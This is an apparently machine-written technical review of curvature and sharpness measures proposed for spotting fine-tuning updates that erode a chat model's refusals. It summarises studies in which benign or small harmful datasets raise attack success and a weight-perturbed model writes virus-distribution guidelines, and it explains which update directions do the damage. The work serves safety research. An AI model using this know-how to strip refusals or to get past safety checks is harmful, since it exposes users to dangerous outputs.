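# Sharpness measures for spotting unsafe weight updates in fine-tuned language models

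## Fine-tuning, refusals and three meanings of a sharp update

Sharpness measures describe how quickly a neural network's performance changes when its weights change slightly. Researchers have long used them to study how networks train and how well they generalise to new data. They also have a newer use in AI safety. A developer who trains a chat model further on new data can unintentionally weaken its refusals of harmful requests. Several research groups have proposed numbers, computed from the weights or from the curvature of a loss, that might reveal this damage before anyone sees a harmful answer.

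Such a check is in demand partly because so many modified models are in circulation. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports that Hugging Face offered more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B in July 2025. Developers often release models without their full training data, and testing with prompts finds only the faults that the chosen prompts bring out. A measure that needs only the weights would, in principle, avoid that limit. But researchers use "sharp" for three different quantities, which can rank the same updates in opposite orders.

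### Weights, losses and fine-tuning

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Its weights, which are billions of numbers mostly arranged in matrices, determine those probabilities. Training changes the weights to lower a loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the text it should produce. The standard loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over a dataset. The same model therefore has a different loss for each dataset, and a change in the weights can lower its loss on arithmetic answers while raising its loss on refusals. The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and training consists of many small steps in the opposite direction.

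Fine-tuning continues this process on a finished model with a smaller dataset. Let θ stand for the weights before fine-tuning and Δθ (delta-theta) for the weight update, the difference between the weights after and before. Fine-tuning then looks for the Δθ that minimises

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

where each training example i consists of a system prompt s, a user's message u and the desired answer a. The notation follows Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. The sum has no term for safety. If the dataset contains no refusals, nothing in the objective holds the model's existing refusals in place.

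Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains only two thin matrices for each chosen weight matrix, adding their product to it. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with thin matrices of width 16 adjusts 131,072. *LoRA* (2021) reported that the method could cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000 on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. The product of two matrices of width 16 acts in at most 16 independent directions, so a LoRA update occupies few directions regardless of the training data.

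### How researchers score refusals

During post-training, which follows learning from general text, developers teach chat models to refuse some requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes traditional refusal training as teaching the model either to comply fully or to decline outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to "safe-completion" training, which multiplies a score for the answer's safety by a score for its helpfulness, each between 0 and 1, so a partial answer that stays within the rules can earn a high reward. An answer from such a model can be harmless without being a refusal, so the definition that a study's judge applies matters more.

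The usual measure is the attack success rate. A researcher puts a fixed set H of harmful requests to the model, a judge (usually another language model) labels each answer, and the attack success rate is the share labelled unsafe:

ASR(θ) = (1/|H|) × (number of requests in H that receive an unsafe answer).

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this form, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Qi and colleagues instead had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, using 330 requests in 11 prohibited categories. They reported both the average rating and a "harmfulness rate", the share of answers rated 5.

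Later studies build on Qi and colleagues' 2023 findings, which used these scores. Qi's team fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The model's average harmfulness score rose only from 1.05 to 1.79 on the five-point scale, but its harmfulness rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% on the same data. Deliberate attacks did far more damage, with just ten harmful examples raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 88.8%.

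Both models are old, but the effect persists in newer ones. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used five benign datasets to produce 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Their judge sorted answers into refusals, deflections, compliance and incoherent text, and they counted only compliance as harmful. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions. Instruction-style data such as Alpaca caused most of the increase. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, barely reduced refusals except in OLMo-2-13B, where compliance rose by 23 to 35 points.

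A useful sharpness measure has to distinguish those 84 fine-tunes from the other 54, but the scores it must predict are noisy. When Cao and colleagues repeated a fine-tune with a different random seed, harmful compliance typically shifted by about 5 points and in one case by 26. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, also found surprising variance in safety results after seemingly inconsequential changes to the fine-tuning set-up.

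The training method also matters. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the Llama-3.1-8B fine-tunes that weakened refusals complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests after LoRA and 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues found a much wider gap when they trained the same model on only 100 Alpaca examples. Its attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4% after full fine-tuning but was 2.4% after LoRA. They used different learning rates and batch sizes for the two methods, so LoRA's restriction to few directions may not account for the whole difference.

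### Hessian, Fisher matrix and singular values

The gradient is the slope of the loss, and curvature is how fast that slope changes. For a model with n weights, the curvature is described by the Hessian H, an n-by-n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of the loss with respect to weights i and j. The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions that split this curvature into separate parts, and each eigenvalue is the amount of curvature along its eigenvector. The loss climbs steeply on both sides along an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue and hardly bends along one with an eigenvalue near zero.

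A model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 64 billion billion entries, so researchers don't write it out in full. They estimate its largest eigenvalues from its products with chosen vectors, which still takes a lot of computation. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, note that such estimates can take hundreds of rounds and that most earlier studies were limited to models with up to around 10 million weights.

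Safety researchers often work with the Fisher matrix instead, which measures how much small weight changes alter a model's output probabilities on given data. For each prompt x one draws answers y from the model itself, takes the gradient of log p(y | x), multiplies that gradient by its own transpose, and averages:

F(θ) = E[∇log p(y | x) ∇log p(y | x)ᵀ].

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, explain how the two matrices are related. F is the Hessian of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it approximates the Hessian of the loss when the model already fits the data well. They also warn against a common shortcut, the "empirical Fisher", which takes the answers from the dataset rather than from the model and generally does not capture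 curvature. This matters for the safety literature because Guo and colleagues compute sharpness from the empirical Fisher, with a fixed refusal as the answer to each harmful prompt.

Singular values belong to the update rather than to any loss. Let ΔW be the update to one weight matrix. Singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of simple pieces,

ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

Each piece detects one pattern vᵢ in the matrix's input and adds a multiple of one pattern uᵢ to the matrix's output. The singular value σᵢ is the piece's strength. Zhong and Raghunathan use the strongest pieces to look for behaviours that a model acquired during fine-tuning.

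### Three quantities called sharp

The oldest meaning of sharpness is the curvature of the loss at a model's weights. Kalra and colleagues use the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the direction where it is greatest. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also use the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, and point out that rescaling a network's layers can change both numbers without changing its outputs. Both measures are calculated from one model and one dataset, without using any update, so an aligned model has the same sharpness whether a customer later fine-tunes it on Alpaca or on GSM8K.

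Sharpness depends on which loss is measured, so a model may be flat for the fine-tuning loss and sharp for the refusal loss, or the reverse. People who study training usually measure the loss being minimized, because the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian limits the learning rate. Plain gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds roughly 2 divided by that eigenvalue. A question about safety calls for the loss on refusals. Guo and colleagues compute the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix, block by block, on harmful prompts paired with refusals. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) tests flatness without derivatives, by adding random changes to the weights and averaging the safety of the resulting copies.

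Directional curvature, the curvature along an update's own direction, is a different number. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, define it as

κ(Δθ; H) = ΔθᵀHΔθ / ‖Δθ‖²,

where ‖Δθ‖ is the length of the update. The result is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, and each eigenvalue's weight is the share of the update's squared length that lies along its eigenvector. It can never exceed the largest eigenvalue, and it can lie far below it. Two losses come into play when the question is about safety: the fine-tuning loss determines Δθ, and the refusal loss supplies H. Kalra and colleagues devised a "relative" sharpness for this kind of case, the curvature of one loss along the steps that lower another, though they applied it to general abilities during mathematics training and not to refusals. Watts and colleagues were likewise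 concerned with the loss on general text.

An update is concentrated when a few of its singular values hold most of its squared size, a property that does not involve the loss. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compares several formulas that express concentration as a single number. All of them ignore the update's overall scale, so making an update a thousand times larger does not change its score. Guo and colleagues also describe the Fisher matrix on refusals as concentrated, but they mean that a few eigenvalues dominate the curvature, which does not indicate the direction of any particular update.

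### The quadratic formula and a model with two weights

For a small update, the change in a loss L is approximately

L(θ + Δθ) − L(θ) ≈ gᵀΔθ + ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ,

where g is the gradient at the starting weights. At a minimum of the loss the gradient is zero, which leaves

change in loss ≈ ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ = ½ ‖Δθ‖² κ(Δθ; H).

The damage is half the squared length of the update times the curvature along the update's direction. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to safety, with the Fisher matrix in place of H.

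A model with two weights, a and b, shows how the three quantities can differ. Suppose the model is at a minimum of its refusal loss, with curvature 100 along a, curvature 0.01 along b, and no interaction between them. The weights are the diagonal entries of a two-by-two matrix whose other entries stay at zero, so the singular values of an update are the sizes of the changes in a and b. The curvature at the starting weights, measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, is 100 in every case below.

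| Change in a | Change in b | Share of squared size in the strongest direction | Directional curvature | Rise in refusal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 100% | 100 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 50 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 99% | 1 | 0.505 |

A step of 0.1 along a raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. A step of 1 along b, ten times as long, raises it by ½ × 0.01 × 1² = 0.005. Since the loss is a negative logarithm, the first step reduces the probability of the refusal text to about 61% of its old value (taking the geometric average over prompts), and the second leaves it at 99.5%. Both updates are as concentrated as an update can be, but the first raises the loss a hundred times as much.

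Moving a and b by 0.1 each gives an update with no concentration, yet it does as much harm as the step along a alone. So a concentrated update can be harmless and a spread one harmful. The last row of the table is the strongest counterexample to judging safety by the singular values. Ninety-nine per cent of that update's squared size lies along the harmless weight b, but the remaining one per cent causes nearly all of the damage. The update's directional curvature is only 1, a hundredth of the maximum, which would also look reassuring if it were not multiplied by the squared length.

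Measuring the wrong loss can reverse the ranking. If the fine-tuning loss were sharply curved along b and flat along a, a developer who computed curvature from the fine-tuning data would flag the step along b and pass the one along a.

The arithmetic depends on the model starting at a minimum of the refusal loss. Springer and colleagues make this assumption and call it idealised, though they say their main results extend to weaker conditions. A released chat model is trained to balance refusing with many other aims, so its refusal loss may still have some slope. Even a small slope can matter in flat directions. With a gradient of 0.1 along b, the step of 1 would change the loss by 0.1, up or down depending on the sign, which is twenty times the change due to curvature.

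The other condition is that the update is small. Watts and colleagues tested the formula on models with 60 million weights that they had fine-tuned on computer code, comparing predicted with observed loss on general text. The prediction was usually too high. It was close at low fine-tuning learning rates, but the overestimate grew with the learning rate, so on those models the formula worked better as a rough upper bound on the damage than as an estimate of it.

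## The view that a wide safe region predicts how well a model survives fine-tuning

Some researchers think a chat model's weights lie in a region where the model keeps refusing harmful requests, and expect a model with a larger region to survive fine-tuning better. ShengYun Peng and three co-authors introduced this view in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* and called the region a "safety basin". Their score, VISAGE, is computed before fine-tuning and requires no assumptions about the customer's data. It measures flatness around the starting model's weights, using attack success instead of a loss.

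### Random changes and the safety basin

Peng's team draw a random direction d from a normal distribution and rescale it in each layer i to the length of that layer's own weights:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) × ‖θᵢ‖.

The altered copy has weights θ + αd̂, so α = 0.1 moves each layer's weights by a tenth of their norm. Without the rescaling, a model with large weights could look flatter than one with small weights because the same noise disturbs it less. At each of 20 values of α, the copy responds to 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public set of 520. A program searches the responses for stock refusal phrases and counts every response without one as a successful attack.

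For Llama-2-7b-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, attack success stayed near its original level up to some value of α and then rose almost vertically. The pattern held with a language model as the judge and with a second set of requests. The 13-billion-weight version of Llama-2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion-weight version.

The outer part of these plots mixes two kinds of failure. At α = −0.25, Llama-2 stopped refusing and wrote fluent guidelines for creating and distributing computer viruses. At α = 0.5 and −0.5, it produced gibberish, even when asked to do a simple sum. Gibberish contains no refusal phrase, so the program counts it as a successful attack. Llama-2 stayed fluent until α reached about 0.4 in either direction, so the step is not just a breakdown of language.

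The basin also depends on the requests used to test the model. Four jailbreak prompts that other researchers had designed to get past Llama-2's refusals worked on the original model but often failed on copies with slightly altered weights, so the original was less safe against those prompts than some of the copies were.

### How VISAGE is calculated

VISAGE (volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation) averages the safety margin of the altered copies. Along one random direction it is

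VISAGE = average of [100 − ASR(θ + αd̂)], with α drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5,

where ASR is the attack success rate in per cent and the average covers only copies whose ASR is below 100. Peng's team take the mean over three random directions, because three gave nearly the same result as eight.

Excluding the copies that fail completely has an odd effect. Suppose a researcher tests two models at eleven evenly spaced values of α, and each model's results are symmetric around zero.

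| Attack success at | α = 0 | ±0.1 | ±0.2 | ±0.3 | ±0.4 | ±0.5 | VISAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide basin, sloping edge | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 88.6 |
| Narrow basin, sheer edge | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100 |

In the wide basin, seven copies have an ASR below 100%. Five have a margin of 100 and two have a margin of 60, so the score is (5 × 100 + 2 × 60) / 7 = 88.6. In the narrow basin, only three copies count, and each has a margin of 100, so the score is higher, at 100. Averaging over all eleven copies would reverse the order, with 56.4 for the wide basin and 27.3 for the narrow one. As defined, VISAGE therefore doesn't measure the width of the safe region. Peng's team describe it as an average depth and suggest width as a separate measure for future work.

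VISAGE separates models that ordinary tests rate almost equally. The four models answered between 0.19% and 2.5% of the AdvBench requests before any change to their weights, but their VISAGE scores were 90.40 for Llama-3, 85.32 for Llama-2, 82.04 for Mistral and 77.37 for Vicuna. Llama-3 had no default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), so Peng's team gave it Llama-2's.

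A VISAGE score describes a model together with its system prompt, and changing the prompt can change the score greatly. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 scored 74.11 with its default prompt, 20.78 with none and 86.24 with a prompt optimised for safety, although its weights were the same each time. Computing the score also requires harmful requests and a judge to assess the answers. Three directions, 20 values of α and 80 requests produce 4,800 answers, compared with 80 for a plain test of the original model.

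*Aligned but Fragile* (2026) casts some doubt on the claim that safety stays constant inside the basin. Adding noise to the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored highest of the four models, consistently raised its attack success rate, as did quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. The size of the noise may explain part of the disagreement. Fisher measurements of aligned models offer a separate check.

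### The original fine-tuning test

Peng's team tested the prediction on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, two models built from the same pretrained Llama-2 weights. They fully fine-tuned each model for five passes over 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. Attack success on all 520 AdvBench requests was as follows:

| Model | VISAGE | Before fine-tuning | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
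| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 85.32 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.26 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

Llama-2, which had the higher VISAGE score, was safer after each fine-tune, as predicted. But the 12-point gap in VISAGE corresponded to a gap in attack success of only 4 points after 10 examples and 1.3 points after 100. By then both models complied with nearly all harmful requests, so a developer who chose Llama-2 for its score would have gained almost no safety. On the smaller set of 80 requests, attack success reached 100% for both models after 100 examples.

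Two models are too few to establish a correlation. A score unrelated to safety would rank the two correctly half the time, and the three dataset sizes only retest the same pair. Even the largest gap in the table is smaller than the shift of about 5 points that Cao and colleagues typically saw when they changed the random seed.

Vicuna's score is uncertain. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* lists it as 73.26 beside the fine-tuning results and as 77.37, with the default prompt, in the comparison of system prompts. The higher score would shrink the gap with Llama-2 from 12 points to 8. The lower score is close to the 73.56 that Vicuna scored without a system prompt, but Peng's team don't explain why 73.26 and 77.37 differ.

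The VISAGE score doesn't account for the fine-tuning data, which can greatly change the outcome. Peng's team also fine-tuned both models on the 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safe ones, this time for ten passes, and attack success was only 0.2% for Llama-2 and 1.3% for Vicuna. Llama-2 had reached 95.4% with the other dataset, despite having the same starting weights and VISAGE score.

Like the curvature at a model's weights, VISAGE doesn't depend on the update, so it can't predict differences in safety between fine-tunes of the same model. It would give only eight distinct scores to Cao and colleagues' 138 fine-tunes. It would also give the same score to two fine-tunes of one aligned model, although Guo and colleagues measured attack success of 83% after training on 100 random benign examples and 54.2% after training on 100 chosen to avoid strongly conflicting gradients. A developer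 could still use the score to choose a base model, but not to decide whether a finished fine-tune is safe to release.

Peng's team also plotted the weights after each pass of harmful training, along the line from the starting weights to the final ones, and described the model as being dragged out of its basin. Because the starting model refuses harmful requests and the final one doesn't, attack success has to rise somewhere along that line. The plot shows how early it rose, but not whether training crossed the same edge that was found with random weight changes.

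### A later test with benign data

Some later researchers recalculate VISAGE after fine-tuning to measure damage or repair. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, did so with two newer models and harmless data. They fine-tuned each model on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a public set of 15,000 instructions and answers. They compared three selections of examples, which were those with the largest gradients at the starting weights, those with gradients close to the median, and a random sample. They averaged VISAGE over 100 random directions.

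| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B: VISAGE | Qwen2.5-7B: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: VISAGE | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 2.1% | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% | 48.9 | 15.1% |
| Random | 57.0 | 12.7% | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| Near-median gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% | 59.3 | 4.9% |

Within each model, the recalculated score ranks the three fine-tunes in the same order as attack success does. This is a modest success, because the score is an average of attack success over copies of the fine-tuned model, and a developer could measure attack success directly with a small fraction of the computation.

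Peng's team proposed using the starting scores as a forecast, but here they put the two models in the wrong order. Qwen started at 78.5 and Llama at 67.7, yet Qwen was less safe after all three fine-tunes. However, Bach and colleagues set the range of α separately for each model, so the two scores may not be on the same scale. They also used LoRA to train both models on four datasets in turn. In that test Qwen was safer, as the starting scores would predict, with an average attack success rate of 36.7% compared with 44.2% for Llama, but the rates varied so much between stages that the gap means little. Neither result settles whether VISAGE can rank models, and each again compares only one pair.

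### Why random directions say little about a trained update

The more basic problem with VISAGE is that fine-tuning doesn't move weights at random. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared random directions with those produced by training and with the worst direction they could find. For the random case, they added independent noise to every weight, without rescaling by layer. Qwen2.5-7B kept a perfect safety score on AdvBench until the noise passed 0.001 per weight. Its coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.80 at 0.003 and to zero at 0.006.

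Chen and colleagues found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge as well as for refusals, whereas Peng's team had considered the shape unique to safety. Chen's team attributed the disagreement to scoring. If a test records only whether an answer is right, small changes in probability don't affect the result, while a score based on the probabilities changes smoothly. Part of the basin's flat floor therefore comes from counting each attack as either a success or a failure. The basins were wider in larger models. The 0.5-billion-weight Qwen model had no clear basin, and the 32-billion one had a basin nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's.

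Chen and colleagues used gradients to search for the most damaging direction, keeping it the same length as the random noise. Every ability collapsed after a very small move along it. Trained updates fell between the random and worst-case directions. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its official long-context version looked much like a random one. The direction of an Alpaca fine-tune had a narrower basin. Ten training steps on harmful AdvBench data gave a direction along which refusals collapsed quickly while the other abilities survived.

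The same paper includes a bound on the damage that any update can do, even a malicious one. Let p be the average safety score, from 0 to 1, of copies with noise of standard deviation σ on every weight. After an update Δθ, the noisy copies of the new model score on average at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δθ‖/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues established that p is at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003. An update of length 0.003 then leaves a guaranteed score of 0.61, and one of length 0.01 leaves only 0.02. The guarantee covers noisy copies of the fine-tuned model, not the exact weights that a developer would release.

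Their measurements of real updates to Qwen2.5-7B are much longer than that.

| Change to the weights | Length |
|---|---|
| Random noise with σ = 0.003 | 251 |
| To the official long-context version | 152 |
| Back to the pretrained base model | 26 |
| Alpaca fine-tune, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| Alpaca fine-tune, lower learning rate | 0.25 |
| Fine-tune on harmful AdvBench data | 0.071 |
| Limit of the guarantee | 0.01 |

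Every trained update in the table is too long for the guarantee to apply and far shorter than the random noise that the model tolerates. Chen and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning stays inside the basin. But the update from harmful data also stays inside, at about 1/3,500 of the radius. So does a return to the base model, which would undo all of Qwen's post-training, at about a tenth of the radius. The long-context update is about 2,000 times as long as the harmful one, yet its direction behaves like harmless noise. Staying within this radius is therefore no evidence that an update is safe. The comparison is incomplete because Chen and colleagues stretched each direction to the length of the noise before plotting it and don't list attack success for the harmful update at its actual length.

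Both results can be true because the loss increase from random noise depends on the average curvature over all directions, whereas training can move the model along just a few. Noise of standard deviation 0.003 on 7 billion weights has a total length of about 0.003 × √7,000,000,000 ≈ 251, but this is spread over 7 billion perpendicular directions, so the noise typically moves the model by only 0.003 along any one of them. Suppose the refusal loss had a curvature of 100 along one direction and was flat along all others. By the quadratic formula, the noise would raise the loss by about ½ × 100 × 0.003² = 0.00045. An update of length 0.071 straight along the curved direction would raise it by ½ × 100 × 0.071² = 0.25, about 560 times as much.

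Peng's team plotted the path of fine-tuning along the line between the starting and final weights because, they note, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the small set of directions in which training moves. VISAGE still relies on random directions.

Resistance to noise may still help predict how much a model forgets in general. Chen and colleagues trained two versions of a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights, one with noise added to its weights during pretraining. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the loss on general text rose from 2.97 to 3.37 in the noise-trained model and from 2.94 to 3.49 in the other. This supports a link between flatness and retained ability in a small model, but the experiment didn't measure refusals.

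### A basin that is wide one way and narrow another

If direction matters more than distance, a map of the safe region needs informative directions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, use the alignment direction, which is the aligned chat model's weights minus those of its unaligned base model. They pair it with a harmful direction, which they obtain by fine-tuning on harmful data. Their "narrow safety basin" is the set of points

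θ + α d_aligned + β d_harm, with |α| ≤ ε₁ and |β| ≤ ε₂,

at which attack success stays below a chosen threshold, where ε₁ is much larger than ε₂. On their scale, Llama-2 tolerated a move of 0.1287 along the alignment direction and 0.0099 along the harmful one, a ratio of 13. The ratio was 44 for Qwen-2 and 67 for Gemma-2.

Yang and colleagues turn this into a defence, also called AsFT, by adding a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

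L = L_task + λ ‖(I − C) ΔW‖².

C projects the update onto the alignment direction, so the penalty applies to the part of the update perpendicular to that direction, and λ sets the penalty's strength. In the main experiments, Llama-2 was trained with LoRA on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. The share of unsafe answers, averaged over four tasks, was 35.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, 14.5% with Safe LoRA, an earlier method that projects a finished update onto an alignment subspace, and 6.9% with AsFT. AsFT also had the highest average task accuracy, at 65.6% compared with 63.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. Across four models trained on a news-classification task, AsFT cut unsafe answers from 43.1% to 7.6%.

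These are good results for a defence against poisoned data. They are weaker evidence about harmless data, because ordinary fine-tuning on the clean news task left only 2.4% of answers unsafe, and AsFT lowered that to 1.6%.

Yang and colleagues argue that leaving the alignment direction destroys safety, but their measurements don't fully support this. Nearly every random direction is roughly perpendicular to the alignment direction, yet Peng's team and Chen and colleagues could move a long way along random directions before refusals failed. The danger must therefore lie in particular directions within the perpendicular space. Yang and colleagues also report that harmful updates are closer to perpendicular to the alignment direction than random ones are. The cosine (a measure of overlap from −1 to 1) was about 0.0006 for harmful updates and 0.0085 for random ones. Two random directions in a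 space of 7 billion weights would typically have a cosine near 0.00001. Both reported figures are far larger, and Yang and colleagues don't state which vectors they compared, so the contrast is hard to interpret.

A simpler explanation may be that the defence works mostly by keeping the update short. If the alignment direction is a single direction among billions, the penalty covers almost the whole update. Yang and colleagues also tested the opposite penalty, on movement along the alignment direction, and found no benefit. That result fits either explanation, since such a penalty would leave nearly all of the update free. Comparing AsFT with a plain penalty on the update's length would help show which is right. Their closest comparison is with Lisa, which limits how far the weights drift but also changes the training procedure in other ways.

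Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked how a model's weights changed during training instead of mapping the space around the starting model. They criticise perturbation studies for focusing on the size of a change and neglecting its direction. As Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples, they measured how far its weights had moved along two "danger" directions, each taken from a separate fine-tune on harmful data. To check that these directions affected safety, they moved the starting model along them and found that its safety fell steadily.

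The harmless training also moved the model along the danger directions. Early on, this movement grew from 0 to about 6, while a safety score from a reward model fell only from 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score fell below 1. Wang and colleagues think the model kept refusing until it had drifted far enough to leave its safety basin. The late drop in the score could also have come from movement in directions they didn't track.

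## The view that updates do harm when they move in high-curvature directions

Random noise barely moves a model along the few directions on which its refusals depend, but training can move it far along them. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (February 2026), Springer and colleagues use the Fisher matrix to identify these directions. They argue that fine-tuning can curve into them even when its first steps avoid them, and that the damage then grows with the fourth power of training time. They also propose the Overlap Score, which measures how far a finished update moves along high-curvature directions. Their experiments test the score but not the fourth-power law.

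### Safety loss as a divergence

Springer's team describe a skill such as refusing by an ideal distribution D of prompts x and answers y. A model's utility on the skill is the average log-probability that it gives to the ideal answers:

u(θ) = E[log p(y | x; θ)], with (x, y) drawn from D.

The safety loss is the fall in utility, Δu = u(θ*) − u(θ), where θ* is the aligned model's weights. If the aligned model is assumed to match the ideal exactly, the safety loss equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the aligned model's answers to the fine-tuned model's answers, averaged over prompts.

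The divergence is zero at θ* and can't be negative, so it has no slope there. For a small update, that leaves

Δu ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where F is the Fisher matrix on the safety data. Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, use the same expression to define an ellipsoid of safe updates, which is long in flat directions and short in sharp ones. On LLaMA-3-8B, across 30 tasks, the predicted degradation matched the actual degradation with an R² of 0.991 (1 would be a perfect fit). Keeping only the diagonal of F is cheaper, but this version agreed less well with the full matrix, with an R² of 0.887.

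This is good support for the quadratic formula, but divergence doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. A model that learns to decline in different words diverges further from the aligned model, even if it still refuses every harmful request.

### Why a random update should do almost no harm

Springer's team first work out what would happen if fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction. For an update of length η in a model with n weights, the expected loss is

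E[Δu] ≈ (η² / 2n) × trace(F).

In a model with 8 billion weights and ten sharp directions of curvature 100, a random update of length 0.1 would raise the safety loss by about 0.0000000006 on average, while an update of the same length along one sharp direction would raise it by 0.5.

Real fine-tuning is not so harmless. Springer's team cite earlier reports that refusals fell sharply within five gradient steps. They also cite a finding that changing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while changing a random 3% had a negligible effect. They think the random model fails because it treats updates as unstructured and the Fisher matrix as fixed.

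The lack of structure alone would explain the failure. If the gradient on Alpaca overlaps with the sharp directions from the start, refusals will weaken even if the Fisher matrix doesn't change. Springer's team call this the first-order regime. The model moves into the sharp directions in proportion to the training time t, and the loss grows with t². They regard this as the simpler case and concentrate on tasks whose initial gradient barely overlaps with the sharp directions.

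### The Alignment Instability Condition

Their theory for that case depends on three properties, which make up the Alignment Instability Condition. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at θ*, and let H be the Hessian of that loss. Let P be the projection onto the d eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues, which are the sharp directions for safety.

- **Low-rank sensitivity:** each of the d sharp directions has a curvature of at least λ, and the curvatures of all the other directions add up to no more than a small number ε.
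- **Initial orthogonality:** the fine-tuning gradient barely points into the sharp directions, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
- **Curvature coupling:** the gradient turns towards the sharp directions as training proceeds, so ‖F^½ P H g‖ ≥ γ for some positive number γ.

The product Hg is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along g. In a model with two weights, a and b, learning arithmetic might at first require changing only b. Once b has changed, further improvement may also require changing a. If refusals are sensitive to a, this later change can weaken them, even though the first gradient looks safe.

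The curvature of the fine-tuning loss determines whether training turns towards the sharp directions, and the curvature of the safety loss determines how much damage training does by moving along them.

### How the fourth power arises

The derivation replaces the separate steps of training with gradient flow, a smooth path along which the weights always move against the gradient. For plain gradient descent with small steps, t is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient for each weight, so they follow a different path.

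Near the start, the path is

θ(t) − θ* = −t g + ½ t² H g + terms of order t³.

If g has no component in the sharp directions, the first term contributes nothing there. The second term moves the model into them in proportion to t². The safety loss depends on the square of that movement, so it grows with t⁴. With ε equal to zero, the leading term is

Δu ≈ γ² t⁴ / 8.

For example, if one sharp direction has a curvature of 100 and Hg has a component of 0.2 along it, then γ = √100 × 0.2 = 2 and the safety loss is ½t⁴. The table compares this case with two others, leaving out the higher-order terms. In the third column, the gradient has a leftover component of 0.01 in the sharp direction, and the figures are the theory's lower bound. In the last column, the component is 0.1 and the path doesn't bend.

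| Training time t | No initial overlap | Lower bound with overlap of 0.01 | Overlap of 0.1, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.5 |

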